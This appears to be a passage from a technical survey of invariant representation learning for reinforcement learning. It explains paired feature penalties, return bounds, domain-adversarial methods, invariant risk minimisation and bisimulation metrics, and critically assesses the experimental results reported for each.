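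To prove the bound, imagine two copies of the agent, one acting on white and the other on pink, with the same distribution of starting states. Their action probabilities differ by at most δ at the first step. Both environments respond to actions in the same way, so the probabilities of the states that follow also differ by at most δ. The next choice of action can add another δ. At step t, counting from zero, the probabilities of each state and action together differ by at most (t + 1)δ, and total variation distance can never exceed 1. If no reward is larger in size than r_max, the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 2r_max times that distance. Discounting and adding up the steps gives, for the two expected returns η₁ and η₂,

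|η₁ − η₂| ≤ 2r_max Σₜ γᵗ min(1, (t + 1)δ) ≤ 2r_max δ / (1 − γ)².

The second expression is simpler but looser, because it drops the limit of 1.

With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, the loose bound is 2 × 0.02 / 0.01² = 400. Rewards between −1 and 1 keep every discounted return between −100 and 100, so two policies can differ by at most 200 and the loose bound gives no information. In the tighter bound, the limit of 1 takes effect from the 50th step. This bound is about 158, still most of the possible 200, even though the action probabilities never differ by more than two percentage points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 20 would require a δ of about 0.001.

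The bounds are even less useful for Q-learning, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value has action probabilities of 0 and 1. If a pink background reverses its choice in a single state, the total variation distance there is 1, and the tighter bound rises to its maximum of 200. The theorem shows why consistent actions matter, but it provides no useful guarantee for agents like the one Slaoui and colleagues trained on CartPole.

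Even a very small bound shows only that returns are similar across domains, and they could all be low. A policy that ignores its input, for example, has K = 0. Training with the ordinary reinforcement learning loss therefore has to produce a high return in the reference domain. If it does, a small gap means that the return is high in the other domains too.

The penalty also doesn't match the bound, because K depends on the worst state, while the penalty averages over the states that the agent visits. Suppose the squared feature distance is 0 in 99 out of 100 visited states and 1 in the other. The average is 0.01, but the other state could be the one where the pole is about to fall. The agent also visits these states in the reference domain, so one different action on pink may take the cart somewhere that the penalty has hardly covered. Slaoui and colleagues accordingly describe the penalty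 as reducing K over visited states.

The more recent *RobustVLA* (2025) penalises a policy's sensitivity to its observations without using pairs. It takes the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the observation and adds its squared size to the loss, up to a cap. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, such as sensor noise. A change from a white background to a pink one is large, so a policy can have a small gradient at both images and still act differently on them.

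### Smaller features are not more invariant features

The network can lower the squared distance without changing its behaviour. When the encoder ends at the last hidden layer, the network computes its action scores or Q-values from the features f as Wf + b, where W and b are the weights and biases of the final layer. If training divides every feature by 10 and multiplies W by 10, the outputs stay the same, but the penalty falls by a factor of 100.

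A falling penalty is weak evidence of invariance, because shrinking all the features also lowers it. A better measure is the distance between paired features divided by the typical distance between the features of different states, since shrinking affects both distances equally. Measuring how much the final outputs vary between domains also avoids the problem.

Later methods guard against this kind of drift. *SplitJEPA* (2026), a method for learning features without reconstructing images, applies the same squared distance to matched pairs and adds a term that keeps the features from losing their variance. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) trains one encoder for a teacher's observations and another for a student's, and pulls the features of matched observations together while a single policy network learns from them. A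 related problem arises because part of the encoders' objective does not change if the whole feature space rotates or stretches, even though either change would disrupt the policy network. The method therefore also penalises differences between the policy network's raw outputs and those it produced before the encoders' latest round of training.

Slaoui and colleagues take no such precaution. The reinforcement learning loss still requires features that distinguish a left lean from a right lean, which makes a total collapse unlikely, but it does not determine the features' scale.

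### Results on a grid, a cart and a racing car

Slaoui and colleagues report early results on small tasks. The simplest is the three-by-three grid with two equally good routes, where the agent observes its position and an irrelevant number, either 5 or −5. Agents trained on both numbers regularly took different routes depending on the number. Agents trained only on 5, with the penalty, consistently took the same route for both numbers.

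All of these agents solved the task easily, so the penalty improved consistency but not return. Slaoui and colleagues also trained 20 agents at each of several values of λ and compared the gap between the two returns with its theoretical bound. The gap and the bound both fell as λ rose. They used no discounting, which makes the loose bound infinite, but they could calculate the tighter bound because episodes last at most 10 steps.

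On the visual CartPole, they compared three Q-learning agents with the same settings and number of training steps: one trained only on white, one trained with ordinary domain randomisation, and one that acted on white with the feature penalty. Over 10 runs, the penalised agent learned about as fast as the agent trained only on white. Widening the colour range from an eighth of all colours to half did not slow the penalised agent down, but it lowered the scores of the agent trained with ordinary randomisation.

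This comparison of learning curves probably favours the penalised agent. The penalised agent acts only on white, so if each curve records scores in the domains where the agent acts, its task was easier than the randomised agent's. Comparing scores across colours is fairer. A map of scores from a single run varies the amounts of red and blue while keeping green at its maximum. Across this map, the penalised agent scored consistently high, while the randomised agent's scores were generally lower and varied much more.

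The variation in value estimates is firmer evidence because it comes from 10 runs. Slaoui and colleagues changed the background colour in a sample of states and measured the standard deviation of the estimated values across colours. Ideally this would be zero, because the correct value of a state does not depend on the background. It was 10.1 for the agent trained on white, 6.2 for the randomised agent and 3.7 for the penalised agent. The penalty therefore reduced the variation by about 40% compared with ordinary randomisation. Shrinking the features cannot explain this reduction, since the final layer would have to restore their scale to predict the right values.

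The penalised agent did consistently better over 10 runs on the lighter greys inside the large training range, but both agents did poorly on the dark greys outside it. Slaoui and colleagues point out that the penalty offers no guarantee beyond the training range, and they recommend making the range as large as possible. This is easier with the penalty than with ordinary randomisation if a wide range does not slow learning.

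In another test, the agents were trained only on very dark and very light colours. The penalised agent's features for the two groups overlapped, and they changed less across the unseen greys in between than the randomised agent's did. The evidence is two-dimensional plots of the features, without scores for the unseen greys, so it supports a claim about features but not about return.

Slaoui and colleagues also tried the method on CartPole with varying physics. The agent observed the usual four numbers for position and motion, plus the pole's length and the strength of gravity. It trained on two settings, a pole length of 0.5 with gravity of 9.8 and a pole length of 1 with gravity of 50. The penalty in effect teaches the agent to ignore pole length and gravity. Over 100 runs, the randomised agent learned more slowly and less steadily than the penalised one. It also scored well only in two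 separate regions around the training settings, while the penalised agent's scores were more even across new lengths and strengths of gravity.

The return bound does not cover this experiment, because the environment responds differently in the two domains. The result instead suggests that one rule for pushing left or right can balance many different poles. The scores on new settings come from only five training runs with four test episodes each. They also do not show what happens when the best force depends on the physics, as it did in the friction example.

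The strongest evidence about return comes from a car-racing game in which part of the background could be any colour. The agents used PPO and took two stacked frames as input. The table gives average returns over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Original background | All colours |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, original background only | 554 ± 68 | 60 ± 53 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 622 ± 81 | 324 ± 51 |
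| Penalty, λ = 50 | 640 ± 40 | 553 ± 80 |

Without the penalty, the agent lost nearly all of its return when the colour changed. With λ = 50, it earned about as much across all colours as the unpenalised agent earned on the original background. The difference between the two columns fell from 494 to 298 and then to 87. Return on the original background was somewhat higher with the penalty, but the intervals overlap.

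The table has no row for ordinary randomisation, which failed to learn a successful policy in the available training time. Training with the penalty succeeded in that time, but the experiment does not establish how the two methods would compare after longer training. All the test colours lay inside the range that the penalty covered, so the experiment tested interpolation.

### Where to apply the penalty and how strongly

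A designer can compare paired observations at any layer of the network, including its output. In *Improving the Generalization of Visual Navigation Policies Using Invariance Regularization*, Aractingi, Dance and colleagues (2019) studied agents that navigate using images in VizDoom, an environment based on a first-person video game, with hundreds of wall and floor textures. The agents overfitted to their training environments even when they trained in several at once. Aractingi and colleagues added a term that encourages the policy itself to stay the same under changes that should not affect the action, which improved performance in unseen environments.

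An output penalty acts directly on the quantity in the return bound. Such penalties often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so if the KL divergence is 0.0008 in every state, the action probabilities differ by at most 0.02. A feature penalty gives no such guarantee unless the size of the final layer's weights is limited.

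Slaoui and colleagues penalise the last hidden layer instead, and note that other choices are possible. An output penalty could make performance in training conflict with consistency between domains, because an agent can bring two sets of action probabilities closer together by making both less decisive. If it favours left on white and right on pink, moving both towards 50:50 reduces the output penalty but makes the agent worse at balancing the pole. With a hidden-layer penalty, the final layer can still produce decisive action probabilities from what the features have in common.

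The form of the output penalty may also matter. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines penalties that compare an agent's policies for an original image and an altered one. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two policies affects training. If training adjusts policy p while holding policy q fixed, reducing KL(p‖q) also favours a more random p. The paper reports less stable training with KL(p‖q) and recommends KL(q‖p).

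Later results show that an output penalty can work well. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) made pairs by altering camera images, without rendering the state again. They trained agents on five simulated control tasks with normal backgrounds and tested them on a difficult set of video backgrounds. Their comparison agent already learned from altered images and used extra losses to keep its value estimates focused on the relevant pixels. Adding a KL penalty on the policy raised its average score from 733 to 819 over three runs. Scores rose on all five tasks, least in standing (918 to 949) and most in walking (673 to 812).

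In that method, the KL penalty adjusts only the layers that turn features into actions, and other losses train the encoder. The policy can therefore learn to respond the same way to two different sets of features. The gain from 733 to 819 is evidence that making actions consistent helps, but it doesn't show that making the features more alike would have had the same effect.

Other methods penalise differences in value estimates. *rQdia* (2025) compares Q-values across altered images, and *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Raileanu and colleagues that penalises both the policy's KL divergence and the squared difference in estimated values. Two states can have the same value but need opposite actions, as when the pole leans equally far left or right. So a penalty on values alone constrains the features less than a penalty at the last hidden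 layer, which leaves the encoder more freedom but gives it a weaker signal.

Values of λ do not carry over from one method or layer to another. Halving every feature cuts the squared distance to a quarter, so λ = 50 on large features can be a weaker or stronger constraint than λ = 100 on smaller ones. The scale of the rewards also matters, because it changes the size of the reinforcement learning loss relative to the penalty. In the racing game, λ = 50 was better than λ = 10, but Slaoui and colleagues report no larger value there, so the point at which the penalty becomes harmful is unknown.

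A designer can choose λ by trying values that are each several times larger than the last and measuring the return in the reference domain and in domains kept out of training. If the return drops in every domain as λ rises, the penalty is probably removing information that the agent needs. If the return stays high in the reference domain but is low elsewhere, the penalty may be too weak or the pairs may not cover the relevant variation. The size of the penalty is a poor guide because the network can reduce it by scaling down the features.

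### Paired penalties on larger robot models

By 2026, researchers were applying paired penalties to much larger networks. Peng, Fu and colleagues take robot models pretrained on internet data and robot demonstrations, then use PPO to improve them on a simulated task of placing an object on a plate among distracting objects. To make a pair, the method cuts the robot, target object and plate out of the current image and pastes them onto a different background without the distractors. An invariance penalty reduces the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities for the two images.

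A second term discourages the policy from ignoring too much. It rewards the model for changing its action probabilities, up to a limit, when the target object is moved and the scene is rendered again. Peng, Fu and colleagues tested the two terms separately on a model called π0.5. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs of 128 episodes for each test setting.

| Training | New table textures | New lighting | New target poses | More clutter | Average |
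|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| PPO with invariance term | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| PPO with sensitivity term | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| PPO with both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

The PPO baseline also trained with varied textures and distractors, so the invariance term added 12.6 points on top of ordinary randomisation. It helped under new lighting even though the pairs did not vary the lighting directly. The sensitivity term did little on its own and may have slightly hurt performance on new target poses. It rewards any change in the action when the object moves, including a wrong one, so the policy still needs the task reward to learn which change is right.

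Peng, Fu and colleagues tried weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4 using only the invariance term. A weight of 1 worked best overall, and all three positive weights did better than 0 in every test setting. Unlike in the racing game, the benefit did not keep growing with the weight.

They also made pairs by rendering the same scene from different camera angles. Training covered angles up to 20°, where the method and PPO succeeded about equally often (70.4% and 71.0% of episodes). At 24° the method succeeded in 38.3% of episodes, against 27.9% for PPO, and at 28° in 32.9%, against 20.6%. The paired terms can help somewhat outside the training range, but the method's success rate fell by almost half only 4° beyond it. All of these results come from simulation, which supplied exact outlines of the objects. On a real robot, a separate model would have to find the outlines, and it could mislabel parts of the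 target as background or the reverse.

*UniLatent* (2026) also uses the squared distance between features, in this case to transfer skills from one robot arm to another. It renders two arms in the same scene, from the same camera and with their grippers in the same position, and trains an encoder for the first arm to reproduce the features that a pretrained encoder computes for the second. The pretrained encoder is fixed, so the two encoders cannot reduce the distance by shrinking their features together. Both arms also take commands for the gripper's position rather than for individual joints, so the same command suits both, and the shape of the arm becomes close to a nuisance parameter.

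The policy learned from 300 demonstrations per task on a Franka arm and then controlled two other arms without demonstrations on either. It succeeded in an average of 76% of trials across three simulated tasks. With the same pretrained encoder for all arms and no alignment, the average was about 12%, so the general-purpose features were far from invariant to the robot's appearance. This was imitation learning, where the policy copies demonstrated actions, and the encoder was already fixed when policy training began. The result supports the paired penalty as a way to align features but provides no evidence about adding it to a reinforcement learning loss that is changing at the same time.

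Matching a fixed set of features helps only if those features suit the task. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) aligned a robot policy's features with those of a network that represents three-dimensional shape, aiming for more precise manipulation rather than invariance between domains. In unaltered scenes, alignment raised the success rate by 5.25 percentage points early in training, but this advantage later disappeared. With random textures, lighting and distracting objects, the aligned policy's final success rate was 12.88 points lower than that of the policy without alignment.

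Exact pairs are hardest to obtain between simulation and reality, because no one can render the real image. *BIFROST* pairs behaviourally equivalent histories, and its alignment loss reduces the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of next features. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A second network estimates it during training. Comparing distributions allows for some randomness in what happens next.

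## Making features invariant without paired observations

Recordings from a real robot rarely contain the matched images that a paired penalty requires. They usually show which domain each image came from, and several methods train the encoder using only that label. Bisimulation methods can also work without the domain label, because they compare states by the rewards that follow.

### Training the encoder against a domain classifier

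If features contain no information about the domain, no classifier can work out from them which background an image had. Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (DARL), the method that Li and colleagues developed, builds its training signal on this fact. It adds a small network, the domain classifier, which takes the 50 features and gives a probability for each training background. The classifier's loss is

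L_D = −ln P(correct domain | features).

With four backgrounds, a classifier has a loss of 0.11 if it gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, and 1.39 if it can only guess and gives each a probability of 0.25.

Training should lower this loss by adjusting the classifier and raise it by adjusting the encoder. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks does both at once:

1. The encoder turns a batch of images from all the training backgrounds into features.
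2. The critic, the network that estimates Q-values, computes its usual loss L_Q from the features. The same features pass through the reversal layer unchanged and reach the classifier, which computes L_D.
3. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects the loss. It adjusts the classifier's weights to lower L_D.
4. At the reversal layer, it multiplies the gradient by −λ_p before passing it to the encoder. The encoder's weights therefore move to raise L_D, while the gradient from the critic still moves them to lower L_Q.

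The overall loss is L_Q + βL_D, where β scales the classifier's loss. Because of the gradient reversal, the encoder in effect minimises L_Q − λ_pβL_D, so its penalty weight is λ_pβ. The policy also uses the features, but its loss does not update the encoder.

An untrained classifier gives the encoder mostly noise, so Li and colleagues raise λ_p gradually:

λ_p = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p grows in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first million environment steps. The rise is steep at first. λ_p reaches 0.46 after 100,000 steps, 0.85 after 250,000 and 0.99 after 500,000.

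Li and colleagues tested DARL on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. The agent trained on four still backgrounds and was then tested on two new ones with different colours and line shapes. DARL was built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions, and used randomly cropped images. Over three runs, it earned more reward on the new backgrounds than SAC alone in all four tasks, and more than DrQ, which averages value estimates over altered images. In some tasks it also earned more on the training backgrounds. The paper reports these results only as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

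The same agents were then tested on six moving backgrounds, most of them natural videos. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, SAC lost 74.1% of its return and DARL lost 23.5%. Each figure is for the background whose features were furthest from that agent's training features, so the two figures may come from different backgrounds.

Li and colleagues also tried training the encoder to make the classifier give every domain the same probability. This helped too, but the returns were slightly lower and more variable. This method needed a separate step to train the classifier, so a training episode took 30.3 seconds, compared with 23.4 for gradient reversal and 20.4 for SAC.

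### Using images from the target domain

DARL never receives data from the test backgrounds. In *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, Roy and Konidaris (2020) assume that the designer has some images from the target domain, where the agent will work. Their method, WAPPO, trains with rewards in one source domain and also uses unordered target images without rewards. A robot's camera could record such images before anyone had a way to compute rewards in the target domain.

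The loss is L_PPO + λL_Conf. The second term estimates the Wasserstein distance between the source and target features. A second network f gives each feature vector a score, and its training widens the gap

E[f(h(source image))] − E[f(h(target image))],

where h is the encoder. Limits on the weights of f keep the scores from changing too steeply, so that the gap tracks the distance between the distributions. The encoder's training narrows the gap. This still works when the two sets of features are far apart. A domain classifier can then separate them almost perfectly, and moving them slightly closer barely changes its loss, so the encoder gets little guidance. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as the features approach each other.

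Roy and Konidaris modified 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark so that domains differed only in appearance. They ran five trials on the easy versions and three on the hard ones. In the target domain, WAPPO scored higher than all three comparison methods in 14 of the easy games and 12 of the hard ones. Plain PPO did better than WAPPO in the hard maze game. On a coloured CartPole, where the cart and pole fill much of the picture, the best method was VR Goggles, which repaints target images in the style of the source. Roy and Konidaris argue that repainting works less well in the Procgen games because it gives little weight to small objects, such as the player's character.

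Slaoui and colleagues designed their feature penalty for paired observations, and it did much worse in this comparison, where it had no pairs. Suppose an encoder ignores colour perfectly and outputs −1 for a left lean and 1 for a right lean, and the two leans are equally common. Two random images from different domains show opposite leans half the time, so the average squared distance between their features is ½ × 2² = 2. The encoder can reduce this to 0 only by giving both leans the same number. The comparison is therefore a reason not to use squared distance on unpaired images, but it provides little evidence about how the penalty works with pairs.

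### Why aligned features can force mistakes

DARL and WAPPO both align the distribution of features across domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that this alignment can rule out good performance when the correct answers occur in different proportions in each domain.

Suppose that pushing left is correct in 80% of frames in domain A and 20% of frames in domain B, and pushing right is correct in the rest. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any rule that computes actions from them pushes left in the same share of frames, q, in A and in B. In A, the share of left pushes differs from the correct share by |0.8 − q|, so the agent must be wrong in at least that share of frames. In B, it must be wrong in at least |q − 0.2|. Together,

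error in A + error in B ≥ |0.8 − q| + |q − 0.2| ≥ 0.6.

An agent that makes no mistakes in A must therefore be wrong in at least 60% of frames in B. Choosing q = 0.5 could at best split the mistakes evenly, with 30% in each. A larger network or more data cannot lower this bound. However, the bound is on the number of wrong actions, and some wrong actions reduce the reward only slightly.

The theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove also covers features that are only partly aligned:

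error in A + error in B ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)².

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' distributions of correct answers, and d_Z is the same distance between their distributions of features. This distance measures difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. In the example, d_Y is about 0.53, so the lower bound under perfect alignment is only 0.14. The direct argument gives a stronger bound, 0.6. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when the domains' distributions of correct answers differ.

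Aligning features can fail even when both domains have the same mix of classes. Zhao and colleagues construct two domains in which half the examples belong to each class, and an encoder that aligns their features perfectly but swaps the classes in one domain. For every feature value, any classifier using those features is then right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 1. In CartPole, the equivalent would be an encoder that gives a pole leaning left on a pink background the same features as a pole leaning right on a white one. DARL has some protection against this because its agent earns rewards in every training domain, so a swap would make its Q-values less accurate. WAPPO lacks this protection because it receives no rewards from the target domain.

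Zhao and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with gradient reversal on pairs of image collections that contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target collection rose quickly in the first few iterations, then slowly declined. Accuracy on the source collection kept improving during the decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

Paired penalties avoid the limit because they don't require the overall distributions to match. Suppose the correct push is always towards the side the pole leans, and an ideal encoder keeps the lean but drops the background. Features for a left lean then appear in 80% of A's frames and 20% of B's. With equal numbers of frames from each domain, a classifier could identify the domain correctly 80% of the time from the lean alone, so gradient reversal would train the encoder to blur the lean. A paired penalty would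 be zero, since it compares each frame only with the same state in the other domain's colours.

The problem matters in reinforcement learning because the agent's own actions determine which states it visits. If it balances well on white and badly on pink, steep leans are more common on pink and so help identify the domain. When domains differ only visually, this difference in visited states should shrink as the agent learns to act the same way in all of them, which may be one reason why DARL works. When the dynamics vary, the difference may never disappear. With WAPPO, it also depends on how the target images were collected, since images recorded under a poor policy would include many states that a skilled policy rarely visits.

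Before training the encoder, a designer working in a simulator can check whether the agent visits different states in different domains by training a classifier to predict the domain from the true state instead of the image. If the classifier does better than chance, the visited states differ between domains, and perfectly aligned features would have to lose some information about the state.

### Gradient reversal in recent visual agents

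Gradient reversal is still used, often as part of a larger method. *MARVA* (Schenkel and Ramos, 2025) adds it to MaDi, an agent that learns to mask distracting pixels before they reach the encoder. It also adds a contrastive loss that matches each image with an altered copy. Schenkel and Ramos trained on one task, controlling a walking robot. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over three runs. The scores for MaDi come from its original paper. DropBlock is a technique that blanks out patches of the network's internal maps during training.

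| Method | Easy videos | Hard videos | Distracting Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaDi | 895 ± 24 | 504 ± 33 | 570 ± 49 |
| MARVA | 872 ± 36 | 550 ± 120 | 586 ± 80 |
| MARVA with DropBlock | 844 ± 77 | 599 ± 145 | 622 ± 49 |

MARVA did better on average in the two harder settings, but three runs with such a wide spread are weak evidence. Schenkel and Ramos did not report separate full-length results for the classifier and the contrastive loss, so the contribution of gradient reversal is unknown.

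Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, which studied robot policies that follow written instructions. These policies learn by copying demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. In the training data, each of two tasks had its own camera angle. A policy could therefore tell from the view which task to perform and ignore the instruction. With the camera angles swapped, a model called π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials.

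Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to identify the task from the image features and reverses its gradient into the vision part of the network. Removing task information from the features would normally do harm, because the best action depends on the task, but here the instruction provides the same information. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Success with swapped views | Attempts at the wrong task | Success with usual views |
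|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 99 | 70 |
| π0 with scrubbing | 48 | 0 | 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 100 | 66 |
| π0.5 with scrubbing | 28 | 28 | 45 |
| SmolVLA | 10 | 0 | 62 |
| SmolVLA with scrubbing | 73 | 0 | 74 |

Scrubbing worked on π0.5 in only two of the three runs. In the third, the model still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. On a real two-armed robot, a variant of SmolVLA had learned to use the cup's colour and the background to choose between two targets. Scrubbing raised its success rate on swapped cues from 0% to 100%, but in only a single training run. Gerigk and colleagues chose the weight of the classifier's loss partly by its effect on the swapped conditions, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic. In the simulated camera experiment, the chosen weights ranged from 0.5 to 12 across models.

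The features did not become invariant. During training, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, but new linear classifiers trained on the finished features could still identify the task. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the reversed gradient kept changing how the features encoded the task, which made the instruction a more reliable guide. Chance-level accuracy during adversarial training is therefore poor evidence of invariance. A better test is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier.

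### Finding features that support one rule everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation allows features to be more common in one domain than in another, as long as the best way of using them is the same in both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) developed it for supervised learning in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, using the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% from another, the link between grass and cows varies, but the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same.

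With R^e for the average loss in domain e, Φ for the feature map and w for the predictor that uses the features, the problem is to

minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R^e(w∘Φ) over all training domains,

subject to the condition that no other predictor using the same features would have a lower loss in any of them. Invariant Policy Optimization applies the same condition to actions.

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how this differs from aligning features. The first input, x₁, has variance σ². The target is y = x₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance σ², and the second input is x₂ = y + noise, where the noise has variance 1. One training domain has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. The best linear prediction of y from x₁ has a coefficient of 1 in both domains. For x₂, the coefficient is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second. Only the coefficient for x₁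 is the same in both, so invariant risk minimisation should select x₁. A method that aligns distributions would reject x₁ because its variance differs between the domains.

The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the prediction by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and measure how much a small change in w would alter the loss in each domain:

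minimise over Φ: Σₑ [R^e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

A large gradient means that rescaling the prediction would reduce the error in that domain. In the example, predicting y with x₁ makes the penalty zero, but the squared errors in the two domains sum to 30. Predicting 0.965 × x₂ gives errors that sum to 1.9 and an unweighted penalty of about 0.97. The weight λ must therefore exceed about 29 for x₁ to give the lower total, even though x₁ is the only input with a stable link to the target.

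The number of training domains also matters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that, in a linear model where some features vary with the domain, the method finds the correct invariant predictor when there are more domains than such features. With fewer domains, a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the invariant one. A simulator can readily generate more domains, so the first condition is easier to meet under domain randomisation. But the paper also shows that a non-linear predictor can nearly satisfy the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the invariant one on training data without being invariant, so a low penalty does not prove invariance, even with more domains.

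Zhang and colleagues, whose block MDP appeared earlier, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. When the observation is a list of separate variables, their method looks for variables that predict the reward the same way in every domain, then for variables that predict those, and so on back through time. It therefore keeps velocities as well as positions. The search time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

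For images, they train an encoder φ by minimising

J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H,

where J_D is the error in predicting the next image and J_R is the error in predicting the reward. To predict the image, the method combines shared features from φ with features from a second encoder that is specific to each domain. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a domain classifier that receives only the shared features. This version replaces the gradient penalty of invariant risk minimisation with an adversarial classifier, so it too can lose information if the agent visits different states in different domains. Roy and Konidaris add that predicting whole images gives little weight to small but important objects.

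Zhang and colleagues trained on two background colours for the running cheetah and tested on two others. Over 10 runs, their method had lower prediction error in the new domains than a model trained on the pooled data or one that used invariant risk minimisation, which they found "very brittle to tune". This experiment did not measure return. They also trained a policy to swing up a pole using position and velocity readings, along with distractors that were those readings multiplied by 1 in one domain and by 2 in the other. They added noise to the true readings so that the policy would be more likely to rely on the distractors. When tested with a factor of 3, their method had a much smaller gap between training and test returns than SAC or invariant risk minimisation.

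Domain Invariant Q-Learning (DIQL) compares the losses of different domains instead of their features. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2022), in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions*, render each state in two domains. A Q-learning loss needs a current image and a next image, so there are four possible combinations. In L_ERM, both images come from the same domain. In L_DT, they come from different domains, so the agent has to match its value estimate in one domain to a Q-target computed in the other. The objective is

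L_ERM + L_DT + βL_Var,

where L_Var is the variance of the four losses. If the losses are 1, 1, 3 and 3, their sum is 8 and their variance is 1. If all four are 2, the sum is the same but the variance is 0, so the objective prefers the even result.

As published, DIQL needs paired observations to compute L_DT. Used alone, the variance term does not need pairs, because the average loss for each domain can be computed from unrelated recordings. The term constrains the features only indirectly, since a network can have equal errors in two domains while encoding them differently. The network can also equalise the losses by increasing its loss in the easier domain.

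Dupuis and colleagues tested DIQL on six control tasks with moving video backgrounds, changing colours and a moving camera. One of the two images was always clean. Averaged over all difficulty levels, DIQL's score over four runs (the mean of the middle half of scores) was about 30% higher than the baseline's. DIQL raised the score in distracting scenes but lowered it in clean ones. Averaging the losses over the two images, without L_DT or the variance term, had the opposite effect.

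Its scores still fell sharply outside the training range. Agents trained at the "easy" level of distraction lost nearly 40% of their score at the "medium" level. The best value of β also varied by task.

### Comparing states by what follows from them

A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states behave, whatever they look like. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, start from this standard definition:

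d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₐ [(1 − c)·|R(sᵢ, a) − R(sⱼ, a)| + c·W₁(P(sᵢ, a), P(sⱼ, a); d)].

R is the reward, P is the distribution of next states, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions, with d itself as the distance between states. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the future.

Suppose a robot can end up in a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step or in one that gives 0, and c = 0.9. It cannot leave either room, so the distance d between them satisfies d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d, which gives d = 1. Two corridors that give no reward but lead to different rooms are 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 apart. Repainting a corridor does not change its rewards or where it leads, so its distance from the old version is 0. The metric therefore does not depend on nuisance parameters, and it requires no pairs or domain labels.

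Deep Bisimulation for Control trains an encoder so that distances between features match this kind of distance. It samples a batch of recorded steps and shuffles a copy of the batch to form random pairs. For each pair, with features zᵢ and zⱼ, it minimises

(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ))².

P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are a learned model's predictions of the next features, expressed as normal distributions because the Wasserstein distance W₂ between them has a simple formula. If two rewards differ by 0.5, the predictions are 2 apart and γ = 0.99, the features should be 0.5 + 1.98 = 2.48 apart. If the features are actually 3 apart, the loss is about 0.27. The prediction term is held fixed during training so that the encoder cannot lower the loss by changing the target distance.

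This loss omits the maximum over actions, which is hard to compute when actions are continuous, and compares states under the actions the agent took. That can merge states that need opposite actions. If a policy balances equally well from a left and a right lean, the two leans produce the same rewards and equivalent futures, so their distance under that policy is zero. The method also trains the encoder with the Q-learning loss, which still favours encoding the two leans differently.

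Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested Deep Bisimulation for Control on simulated robots over 10 runs. On plain backgrounds, SLAC, a method that learns features by reconstructing images, generally did best. With natural videos in the background, Deep Bisimulation for Control did substantially better than the alternatives. In a motorway driving simulator, over three runs, its final performance was 46.8% higher than the next best method's. It drove 179 metres on average, against 123 for SAC without a special encoder, although its crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's. Li and colleagues later used Deep Bisimulation for Control as a baseline for DARL and could not get good results from it on some tasks, even after adding random cropping.

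The features also depend on the reward used in training. An encoder trained for walking worked for standing and running, which involve the same parts of the state. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues expect it to fail at picking up objects, since objects have no effect on the reward for walking.

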